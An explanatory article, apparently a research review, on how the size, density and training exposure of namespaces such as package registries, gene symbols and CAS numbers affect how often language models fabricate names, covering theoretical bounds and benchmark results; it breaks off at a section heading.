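# How the size and density of a namespace affect how often language models fabricate names

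## What is a namespace, and what counts as a fabricated name?

A namespace is a set of valid names or codes together with the rules for what a well-formed one looks like. Examples include the names of packages in a software registry, the symbols of human genes, the registry numbers of chemicals and the citations of court cases. Large language models often write such names, and some of them do not exist. The question is whether this happens more often when a namespace holds more valid names, or when those names lie closer together.

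A language model can write a non-existent name because it builds names from tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, given all the text so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats. Suppose somebody asks for a Python package that exports invoices from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The model might give "django-" a probability of 0.6, then "invoice" 0.3, then "-export" 0.2 (the numbers are made up). It will write "django-invoice-export" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or about once in 28 attempts. The calculation is the same whether or not a package with that name exists. The official list of packages affects the probabilities only through training. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, contrast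 this with older medical-coding software, which selects from a fixed set of candidates. Such software can select the wrong code, but it cannot return one that is off the list.

### Size, occupancy, neighbours and exposure

A botanical garden might label its flower beds with a letter from A to J and a digit from 0 to 9. If it has ten beds, A0 to A9, the *size* of its namespace, the number of valid names, is n = 10. The number of plausible, well-formed strings is u = 100. *Occupancy*, the share of those strings that are valid names, is p = n/u = 0.1.

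A *near neighbour* is another valid name that is close in spelling or meaning to the intended one. Each bed in this garden has nine, since any two codes differ only in the digit. If the gardener had instead chosen A0, B1, C2 and so on to J9, size and occupancy would be the same, but no two codes would share a character.

*Exposure* is how often a name, or a name paired with what it stands for, occurs in a model's training text. If guidebooks in that text mention "A3, the roses" four hundred times and "A7, the ferns" once, the model has much more exposure to the first pairing. A name can also occur without its pairing, as on a map that prints all ten codes, which would expose a model to the string "A7" without linking it to ferns.

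These quantities tend to change together. If the garden opens ten more beds, B0 to B9, size and occupancy both double, and every old bed gains a tenth neighbour (A3 now has B3 beside it). If visitors write no more about the garden than before, the average exposure per bed also halves. Someone comparing a model's errors before and after the extension could not tell which change had mattered. Lengthening the format separates size from occupancy. With ten beds and codes from A00 to J99, u rises to 1,000 and occupancy drops to 0.01, while the size stays at ten.

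For codes with a fixed format, u can be counted. For free-form names, estimating it takes judgement, since most strings that a registry would accept are gibberish that no model would write. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), an analysis of the names on the Python Package Index (PyPI), lists 24 one-character packages, 706 two-character packages and 7,685 three-character packages. With 26 letters and ten digits to choose from, these are about 67%, 54% and 16% of the possible strings. The most common length is eight characters, and even all 736,344 packages in the registry would fill fewer than one in three million of the possible strings of that length. A single registry can therefore be crowded at one name length and almost empty at another, so a single value of p for all of PyPI would mean very little.

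### Fabrication, substitution and the existence check

If a model is asked for the bed with the ferns and answers C4, it has given a name that does not exist in the namespace, which is a *fabrication* (much of the literature calls this hallucination, and some of it confabulation). If it answers A3, it has given a name that exists but belongs to the roses, which is a *substitution*. Born and colleagues make the same distinction for SNOMED CT, a large international vocabulary of clinical terms, where they call a real code for the wrong concept an alignment error.

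The distinction between fabrications and substitutions matters mainly because fabrications are much easier to count. An *existence check* tests whether an output appears in the official list of valid names. A short script can run this check on a million answers, but finding substitutions requires knowing the right answer to each question.

The existence check misses more wrong answers in a fuller namespace. Suppose a model has learned the right name for most questions and, for the remaining share g, guesses at random among the plausible strings. Each guess is a valid name with probability p. The check flags only the invalid guesses, which make up g(1 − p) of all answers. With g = 10%, it flags 9.9% of answers when p = 0.01 but only 1% when p = 0.9, even though the model guesses equally often in both cases. When p = 0.9, another 9% of answers are guesses that pass the check, and nearly all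 of these are wrong because a random guess has only a 1 in u chance of being the right name.

Some real namespaces are so full that an existence check would miss most random guesses. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) assigns a symbol, such as POPDC1, and a number, in this case HGNC:1152, to each human gene it names. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025), in *Genenames.org*, count 44,476 named genes and cite numbers as high as HGNC:58490, so roughly three-quarters of the numbers up to that one belong to a gene. If a model guessed at random in that range for 10% of its answers, an existence check would flag about 2.4% of all its answers.

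In principle, dividing the flagged share by 1 − p gives g, the share of answers that were guesses. If the check flags 3% of answers and half the plausible strings are valid (p = 0.5), then 6% of the answers were guesses. This assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the plausible strings, which is unlikely. A model probably produces strings from its training data more often than others, and many of those are valid names. More guesses would then pass the check than p predicts, and the corrected figure would still be too low.

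Whether a name exists also depends on how and when it is checked. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested package names first against lists from 2025 and then against the live registries, and every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. The old lists lacked packages that had appeared since. Some of the supposed inventions were also correct import statements, because a Python program may load a package under a different name from the one that installs it (beautifulsoup4 loads as bs4). Churilov judges each name as of when the model wrote it, so a package registered afterwards still counts as a fabrication. That seems the right rule for measuring what a model knew, but it requires the date of every registration. Medical vocabularies raise the same difficulty. The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, lists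 a new release for every month of 2026 up to November, and a code that one release retires was valid in an earlier one.

### Edit distance and check digits

The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. The gene symbols SMIM10L1 and SMIM10L3 are one replacement apart, while SMIM10L1 and SMIM10L2A are two edits apart, a replacement and an insertion. Human typing errors are about this size. Attackers exploit them through typosquatting, which Churilov describes as registering packages one or two edits away from a legitimate one and waiting for somebody to mistype. Naming committees try to avoid names this similar. Seal and colleagues report that the HGNC rejected the symbol CASTL1 for an RNA gene because readers might have taken it for a relative of the protein-coding gene CAST. The committee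 approved CACSTL1 instead, which is three edits from CAST rather than two.

Edit distance is a rough guide to which names a language model will confuse. It is measured in characters, while the model writes tokens. It also ignores meaning. For example, requests and httpx are both Python packages for sending web requests, but their names share only one letter. Edit distance also gives no special weight to a shared opening, which may matter a good deal because the model writes from left to right. On piwheels, 16,046 packages have names that begin with "django-". After writing that prefix, a model still has to choose among all of their endings and every plausible ending that nobody has used.

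People miscopy numbers as well as names, and the designers of many code systems guard against this with a *check digit*, a final digit that a fixed formula computes from the others. The identifiers of chemical substances are a good example. CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that issues them, describes a number with a first group of two to seven digits, a second group of two digits and a single check digit. Water is 7732-18-5. To verify it, set aside the final 5, read the other digits from right to left, multiply them by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and add up the results:

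8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

The last digit of the sum is 5, which matches the number's final digit. If someone mistypes the number as 7732-19-5, the sum becomes 106 and the final digit should be 6, so a program can reject the number as malformed without consulting any list.

A check digit lowers occupancy, because only one of the ten possible endings is correct for any given run of digits. The CAS format has room for just under a billion numbers with a correct check digit, and just under ten billion if the last digit can be anything. CAS says that its registry contains more than 300 million substances. About 3% of all strings in the right format are therefore real CAS numbers, against about 30% of those with a correct check digit. A model that guesses digits and ignores the formula will have some 97% of its guesses flagged by an existence check. For one that applies the formula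 the figure is 70%. So a model can become better at the format, and no better at chemistry, and its measured fabrication rate will fall. (Getting the format right is by no means automatic: most of the malformed SNOMED CT codes that Born and colleagues collected failed on the check digit.)

The check digit does not catch every error. The string 7532-18-5 passes with a sum of 95, because the changed digit has a weight of five and moved by two, which changes the sum by ten and leaves its last digit the same. A check digit also cannot detect when one valid number is substituted for another. If a model gives 64-17-5 as the CAS number for water, the number passes because it is the registered number for ethanol.

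### How large real namespaces are

The size of a namespace depends on what is counted. PyPI's home page shows 928,990 projects, well above the 736,344 that piwheels found in March 2026. Some of the gap is probably growth, and piwheels also left out packages with no published version. The home page of npm, the JavaScript registry, is titled *Build amazing things* and gives only "more than two million packages". *The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026) reports 4,334,379 from the registry's own counter on 27 August, which is an upper bound because it includes placeholders and withdrawn packages. Marcey (2026), in *Third Party Projects*, puts crates.io, the Rust registry, at more than 283,000 packages. SNOMED CT has at least 380,588 codes, since the commercial coding system that Born and colleagues used learned from manual annotations covering that many different codes.

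The last column of the table separates two kinds of name. An *opaque code* is an identifier whose characters are unrelated to what it names, such as HP:0001251, which stands for ataxia in a catalogue of human symptoms. A *transparent name* is one that a reader can partly work out from the thing itself, such as RNF228, the symbol for "ring finger protein 228".

| Namespace | What it names | Number of valid names | Count from | Kind of name |
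|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript packages | at most 4,334,379 | *The npm supply chain in 2026*, August 2026 | mostly transparent |
| PyPI | Python packages | 928,990 | PyPI, live counter | mostly transparent |
| crates.io | Rust packages | more than 283,000 | Marcey, mid-2026 | mostly transparent |
| Human gene symbols | human genes | 44,476 | Seal and colleagues, September 2025 | transparent |
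| SNOMED CT | clinical concepts | at least 380,588 | Born and colleagues, 2026 | opaque, with check digit |
| CAS numbers | chemical substances | more than 300 million | CAS | opaque, with check digit |
| PubMed IDs | biomedical articles | tens of millions | order of magnitude only | opaque |

The table measures only size. Its largest namespaces are the opaque ones, so a simple comparison across its rows would be hard to interpret. The gene list allows a cleaner comparison because every gene in it has both a transparent symbol and an opaque HGNC number. The two namespaces therefore have the same size and refer to the same genes.

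### The hypothesis and its three readings

The hypothesis is that language models get names wrong more often when a namespace is larger or denser. Any of three mechanisms could produce this effect, and they lead to different predictions.

Models may fabricate names in a large namespace because they lack the memory to store all the real ones. A model's *effective memory* for a set of facts is the number of bits it uses to store them, usually far fewer than its parameters could hold. A longer list of names needs more bits. If the list exceeds the model's effective memory, some names will be missing or stored imprecisely, regardless of how close together the names are, and a model with more effective memory for the list should fabricate less often.

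Alternatively, the errors could come from similarity between names. Then the garden with beds A0 to A9 should produce more errors than the one with A0, B1, C2 and so on, although the two have the same size, occupancy and exposure. Adding a thousand names that resemble none of the existing ones should not increase errors. Many of the errors should also be substitutions, where the model gives a similar bed's name instead of the right one.

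Exposure, meaning how often a model has seen a name, could account for much of what looks like an effect of size. Registries grow largely by adding names that hardly anybody writes about. piwheels found that 29.3% of PyPI packages have had only one version, and *The npm supply chain in 2026* describes a spam campaign that put around 140,000 packages with machine-generated names on npm within four days in November 2025. Packages like these raise n without giving a model anything to learn. If models fail on names they have rarely seen, a larger registry will show a higher error rate averaged over all its names, while the rate for popular packages stays the same. Error rates for names with equal exposure should then be the same in large and small registries. The measured error rate also depends on how a study chooses its test questions, because sampling names evenly from the registry picks obscure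 ones far more often than starting from what programmers actually ask for.

No published study appears to have varied size, neighbours and exposure separately in a real namespace, so evidence for one explanation often fits another. Checking only whether a name exists also biases the results. As a namespace fills up, more wrong guesses match valid names, so a model's fabrication rate can fall while its total number of errors rises.

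## How much fabrication does rarity explain?

A model has little basis for recalling a name it has read once or never, and a large registry holds many such names. This explanation has the most developed mathematics of the three. Almost all of the work on it concerns how often a model has read a name. The work applies to namespace size only to the extent that a longer list leaves fewer mentions for each name, and it hardly addresses near neighbours.

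### Facts that appear once in the training text

Suppose a model's training text contains guidebooks that mention the beds of a botanical garden 1,000 times in total, and 200 beds appear only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that its bed appears nowhere in the other 999. The next new mention should therefore be of a previously unmentioned bed about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and it holds however unevenly the mentions are spread across the beds.

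Kalai and Vempala (2024) used it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to derive a minimum rate of fabrication. Their argument applies to *calibrated* models, meaning that the statements a model writes with a given probability appear in real text about that often. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration. A calibrated model trained on the guidebooks must leave about 20% of its probability for beds that are not in them. Because it has no information about which codes those beds have, it spreads the 20% over all the unfamiliar codes. If most of those codes belong to no bed, most of the 20% goes to fabrications.

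With N training documents, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√N

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact and that none contains a falsehood. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. Opaque codes fit this last assumption well, but transparent names such as RNF228 fit it poorly because someone who knows the naming convention can work them out.

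The factor of 300 limits the bound to sparse namespaces. At occupancy p, the ratio of true to false statements is p/(1 − p). Multiplied by 300, this ratio exceeds 1 once more than about one plausible string in 300 is valid, and the bound then guarantees nothing. About 3% of strings in the CAS format are real registry numbers, which is well above that threshold, so the bound guarantees nothing for CAS numbers.

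Kalai and Vempala also point out a case where their argument predicts no fabrication. Most published articles are listed many times on the web, in bibliographies and on their authors' pages, so few of them are facts a model sees only once in training. Models invented references anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited memory as one cause, which the next section covers.

### Writing a name and judging one

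Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a bound without the factor of 300. They compared two tasks, writing a valid string and judging whether a given string is valid, and showed that a model which would do badly at the second must also make errors at the first:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid strings and E is the set of plausible but invalid ones. In the notation used so far, |V| is n and |E| is u − n. The probability that the model writes an invalid string is err.

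The term err_iiv is the model's error rate on the judging task, "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test strings are valid strings from real text, and the other half are random picks from E. The model classifies a string as valid if its probability of writing that string is above 1/|E|. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it classifies as valid and the frequency of those strings in real text.

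Suppose that in the garden with beds A0 to A9 and 100 plausible codes, real text mentions each bed equally often, and a model has learned eight of the ten beds. It gives each of those eight a probability of 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 92 codes. When the model is used to classify codes as valid or invalid, it misclassifies only the two beds it hasn't learned. Those two make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv = 0.1. The eight learned beds have 80% of the model's probability and 80% of the real mentions, so δ = 0. The bound is 0.2 − 10/90, or about 9%, and the actual fabrication rate is 0.2 × 90/92, or about 20%.

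This model could stop fabricating by putting all its probability on the eight beds it knows. That would make δ = 0.2, and the bound would drop below zero. Pretraining discourages this because the training objective heavily penalises giving no probability to codes that turn up in the text. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, the model could predict text better by scaling up or down the probabilities of the strings it passes.

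The term |V|/|E| equals p/(1 − p), so it grows as a namespace fills up. It is about 0.01 when 1% of plausible strings are valid, 0.43 at 30% and 1 at 50%. Since 2·err_iiv can hardly exceed 1, the bound no longer guarantees any fabrication once half the strings are valid. This runs against the simple hypothesis that crowding makes models fabricate more. A weaker lower bound does not prove that fabrication falls, but it should fall, because a random guess is more likely to be a valid name in a fuller namespace.

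A fuller namespace reduces errors only where any valid name will do. The gene POPDC1, for example, has only one correct HGNC number, HGNC:1152. For questions like this, Kalai and colleagues replace |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. The valid responses here are HGNC:1152 and "I don't know". The roughly 58,000 other numbers in the range are all errors, including those that belong to other genes, so the ratio is tiny however full the namespace gets. Filling the namespace turns fabrications into substitutions of other genes' numbers but leaves the total number of errors about the same.

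### How a longer list makes names rare

For arbitrary facts, such as which opaque code belongs to which thing, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. With N training examples, and again with a probability of at least 99%:

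err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, sr is the singleton rate, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers for any question. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 13/√N above the singleton rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

The size of a namespace has its effect through sr. If each of a million mentions is equally likely to go to any of n names, a given mention is the only one of its name when the other 999,999 all go to other names. This happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^999,999, or about e^(−1,000,000/n). For the same million mentions, that probability is 0.005% with 100,000 names, 13.5% with 500,000 and 37% with a million.

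The theorem guarantees much less than these figures. With a million examples, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is about 25% if there are a million names and under 2% if there are 500,000.

In practice, mentions are spread very unevenly across names. A common approximation is Zipf's law, under which the second most popular name gets half as many mentions as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The table compares this distribution with an even one for the same million mentions.

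| Number of names | Singleton rate, even mentions | Singleton rate, Zipf | Names never mentioned, Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 2.4% | 19% |
| 500,000 | 13.5% | 10.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 15% | 78% |

The singleton rate depends much less on size under Zipf's law, because even a small registry has some obscure names and most of the text about a large one still concerns the popular names. Adding text also helps less than one might hope. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

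The last column matters for anyone designing a test, because the failure rate depends on how the test samples names. In a registry of a million names, a calibrated model that remembers every pairing it has read will fail on about 15% of questions if users ask about names in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If a researcher instead samples names evenly from the registry, the model will fail on at least 78%, apart from lucky guesses.

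### Tests on rare facts

The classic evidence that exposure matters comes from general question answering. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that contained both the entities in a question and those in its answer. Models answered more accurately when the count was higher. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a dataset on obscure entities, describes their evidence as both correlational and causal.

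Larger models did better on the rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that accuracy on rare facts in that study rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM family (R² = 0.98), so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of parameters again. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

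In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used popularity instead of document counts. They built a test, PopQA, by sampling facts from Wikidata, a public database, turning them into questions and calculating a popularity for each. Models were again unreliable on the less popular facts.

Current models answer far more factual questions correctly than earlier ones did. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Models answer them without search or other tools. In November 2025 the best accuracy was 39%, reached by both Grok 4 and GPT-5. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79%, even though the update removed questions that had become too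 easy. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Those scores do not separate rare facts from common ones, so they cannot show whether the gap between the two has closed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured that gap in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and having it continue. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four ordinary questions without the passage, and the model had to answer each one correctly in most of eight attempts.

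Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much larger, since the model could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering cut this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Storage was still a serious problem in the small Gemma 3 models. The version with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

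For the strongest models, rarity seems to make a fact harder to retrieve more often than it prevents the model from storing the fact. This complicates the argument from singletons, which attributes fabrication to facts the model never saw. Calderon and colleagues also found that questions are harder when they reverse the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed that order and 74% when it did not. If this also applies to names, the order within each list entry matters. For example, a model given a symptom would be less likely to recall its code if the training text printed the code first.

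Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report much bleaker results in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English, and drew eight answers to each question. They classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most-viewed tenth, every model had at least 58% unknown.

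Neither model size nor reasoning effort made much difference in their tests. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters within the Gemma 4 family raised the share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5% to 12.9%. Turning gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high produced about twenty times as much reasoning and raised the share from 11.5% to 16.1%. Different companies' models also failed on largely the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a shared gap in the models' training data, as the exposure explanation predicts, though they did not examine the data itself.

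Differences between the two studies could account for most of the conflict. The best models in the first study are frontier systems, and its facts come from relatively prominent pages. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their unknown facts are truly missing, because the models failed all eight attempts at 91% to 98% of them. But they did not show the models the original passage. A model could easily fail all eight attempts at a fact that Calderon and colleagues would have counted as stored but hard to recall. It seems that exposure still matters for every model, but that the best ones need much less of it.

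The apparent size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure topics, and the three strongest gave at least one verified answer on more than 97% of the questions. Complete answers were much less common. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave them 5.5% of the time on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave them 52.4% of the time. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts 600 entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata has about them. Llama 4 Scout recalled 6% to 8% of what there was to know in every group. A model that knows this little about even the popular entities can show no effect of popularity.

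These tests are good evidence that rarity causes errors, but none of them counts fabricated names. A wrong answer to a question about a band or a city is usually another real band or city, which is a substitution. The share of errors that are fabrications depends on the namespace.

### Declining to answer

All three bounds depend on calibration, which post-training tends to weaken. A model can then learn to answer "I don't know", which lowers fabrication without adding knowledge. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing never scores worse than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for declining and one may give some.

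Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer should then decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In Epoch AI's own runs of the SimpleQA Verified benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then retested some models with a short added instruction that called the test a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Prompt wording can therefore greatly change a measured fabrication rate while the model's knowledge stays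 the same, so a study that compares namespaces needs to use the same instructions for all of them.

AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident, and it subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This makes it possible to work out how much of the recent improvement came from knowing more. GPT-5 got 39% right in November 2025 and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, so about 49% of all its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so about 12% are wrong. Had it guessed as readily as GPT-5 when it lacked the answer, the figure would have been about 17%. Most of the drop from 49% to 12% therefore reflects greater knowledge, and a smaller part comes from declining more often. (The two models come from different companies and faced slightly different questions, so this is a rough split.)

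A low rate of wrong guesses does not require a strong model. Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on this measure, with wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%.

### Separating rarity from size

In existing namespaces, a longer list usually means that the average name is rarer, so a raw comparison of npm with crates.io cannot separate size from rarity. An experiment could do so by training models on invented gardens such as these:

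| Garden | Beds | Plausible codes | Near neighbours per bed | Mentions per bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| Large, well covered | 100 | 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| Large, thinly covered | 100 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 |

The small garden has beds A0 to A9. The large ones have beds A00 to A09, B10 to B19 and so on up to J90 to J99, which keeps both occupancy and the number of near neighbours the same. If rarity is the whole explanation, models should make equally many errors on the small garden and the large, well-covered one, and more on the thinly covered one. If they make more errors on the large garden even when it is well covered, size has an effect of its own. (The longer codes add one more character to remember, so a careful version would also pad the codes of the small garden.)

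In a real registry, researchers would have to compare names with equal exposure. The most direct way to measure exposure is to count documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but this requires access to the training text. Page views, downloads and the number of database entries are easier to get but only loosely related to what a model has read, and matching names on such a loose measure biases the comparison. Suppose a researcher picks packages with 1,000 downloads from a large registry full of obscure packages and from a small registry of well-known ones. More of the packages from the large registry will be obscure ones whose download count overstates how much people write about them. That group will therefore have lower true exposure on average, and the registry's size will seem to cause errors that are due to rarity.

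## What happens when limited memory must hold a longer list of names?

The singleton bounds concern names that hardly ever appear in a model's training data. If memory is the limit, a longer list should cause errors even when every name appears thousands of times. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate the best a model can do under this limit.

They assume that training covers every valid name, that every other string is invalid, and that the valid names follow no pattern. Rarity therefore has no effect, and the model can tell valid names from invalid ones only by memory. The model's task is *membership testing*. It receives a string and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the string is on the list.

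### How a compressed list lets in false names

Ordinary software can store a list of names in limited memory with a Bloom filter, a method from 1970. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. To store a name, a program uses fixed formulas to compute several positions in the row from the name's letters, then changes the digits there to 1. To test a string, the program computes its positions the same way and accepts the string if they all hold a 1. Every stored name passes, but a string that was never stored also passes if other names have set all its positions to 1. These false matches become more common as more names go into a row of the same length.

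A thought experiment shows how much memory it takes to keep false names out. Imagine a numbered catalogue of rules, each of which accepts a random tenth of all strings. A given rule accepts all n valid names with probability (1/10)^n, so someone would have to search about 10^n rules to find one that does. Writing down the number of that rule takes log2(10^n) bits, or 3.32 bits per name. More generally, with b bits per name, a rule that accepts every valid name will also accept a share

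q = 2^(−b)

of the invalid strings. Each extra bit per name halves this share. Guo and Li prove that no method can do better when valid names are a tiny fraction of all plausible strings.

Their theorem also covers models that give graded confidence. Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence over valid names and μ_N its distribution over invalid strings. The minimum memory per name is the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how different two distributions are:

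KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = sum over confidence levels x of μ_K(x) · log2(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to every valid name and to one invalid string in eight, and zero to all other strings. The sum then has a single term, 1 × log2(1 ÷ (1/8)), which is 3 bits.

Guo and Li show that the optimal pattern for a model short of memory matches the example: some invalid strings get exactly the same confidence as valid names, and the rest get none. They measure errors by log-loss, the usual training penalty, which grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. Suppose a model gave some invalid strings a confidence of 0.4 and never gave that value to a valid name. The 0.4 would then identify those strings as invalid, and lowering it to zero would reduce the loss and take no extra memory. In the optimum, therefore, the only invalid strings with any confidence are ones that the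 model cannot distinguish from valid names.

### A million names and three million

Suppose a model uses 10 million bits to store a registry, and there are 20 plausible invalid names for every valid one. With a million valid names, the model has 10 bits for each and accepts about 0.1% of the invalid names. For every 1,000 valid names, it accepts about 20 of the 20,000 invalid ones, or about 2% of everything it accepts. With three million valid names, it has 3.3 bits for each and accepts about 10% of the invalid names. It then accepts nearly 2,000 invalid names for every 1,000 valid ones, so about 66% of the names it accepts are invalid.

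These figures use the formula for a sparse namespace, but one plausible string in 21 is valid here. At that density, an ideal learner that knew which strings were plausible could store a complete and exact list of the million names in only 5.8 bits per name, so with 10 bits per name it need not make any errors. With three million names and 3.3 bits for each, it would accept about 7.8% of the invalid strings, and 61% of the strings it accepted would be invalid. In this more exact calculation, errors start only when the full list no longer fits in memory, and then they rise quickly.

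Both calculations assume that fabricated names make up the same share of the names a model writes as of the names it accepts. A real model writes familiar names more often, so its fabrication rate would be lower.

### Why a confidence threshold only trades one error for another

In Guo and Li's optimum, the model gives the false names it accepts the same confidence as the valid ones, so having it answer only when it is very confident would either let both through or block both. The confidence-based scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend would not catch these errors either.

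A model can still reduce false acceptances if it forgets some valid names. If it rejects a share f of the valid names and accepts a share q of the invalid strings, the minimum memory per name in a sparse namespace is

(1 − f) · log2((1 − f) / q) + f · log2(f / (1 − q))

The table applies this to the registry of three million names, again with 3.3 bits for each.

| Valid names forgotten | Invalid strings accepted | Invalid share of everything accepted |
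|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 66% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 9% |

A model could get q down to zero in an unlimited universe of strings only by having infinite memory or rejecting everything. Guo and Li point out that the trade-off applies however a system reaches its decision, even if it checks its own answer several times. Only more memory, such as an external list, shifts the trade-off.

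### Tests on random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first trained three small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.58 to 2.18 per string. Each of a model's 30,000 training rounds included all of these valid strings and an equal number of new invalid ones.

The results broadly matched the theory. Most invalid strings got a confidence near zero, but a noticeable minority got the same high confidence as the valid ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. When the training penalty put little weight on valid strings, confidence levels were more spread out than the theory predicts, which Guo and Li attribute to the limits of the architecture.

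They then tested a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random 13-digit IDs and on 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They froze the model and trained only *adapters*, small sets of added parameters. To make false ISBNs, they took a real four-digit opening, added eight random digits and computed the correct check digit. All twelve runs came out 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum. The model did no better on ISBNs than on random IDs, so whatever it already knew about books did not noticeably help. (The false ISBNs may include real numbers of other books, because the filter removed only the 10,000 in the training list.)

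Another test kept the list at 15,145 names but reduced the number of possible strings, which raised occupancy from 0.003 to 0.03 and then to 0.3. Total loss fell as occupancy rose. The table shows the losses converted into the share of invalid strings that a model with the optimal pattern would accept.

| Occupancy p | Equal weight on valid and invalid strings | Four times the weight on valid strings |
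|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 30% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 24% |

Raising occupancy from 0.003 to 0.03 made little difference, as the theory predicts for sparse namespaces. The large drop came at 0.3. At that occupancy the KL divergence is no longer a good measure of memory, because with equal weights it was 3.86 bits per name, while an exact list needs only 2.94.

This test isolates occupancy better than any comparison of real registries could, because the number of names and the exposure of each stay the same. If Guo and Li raised occupancy by shortening the strings, errors fell even though each name gained many more near neighbours. But the training data explicitly labelled invalid strings as invalid. Ordinary text hardly ever lists packages that don't exist, so it gives a language model much less information for distinguishing them from real ones.

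The paper also gives the occupancy of its main experiment as about 0.003, which does not match its description. There are 26^15 (about 1.7 × 10^21) strings of 15 letters, so 15,145 names would occupy about 9 × 10^(−18) of them. An occupancy of 0.003 would require only about five million possible strings. The discrepancy does not affect the main result, since both occupancies are low enough for the theory to apply, but it is unclear which strings the first row of the density test used.

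### Matching names to things

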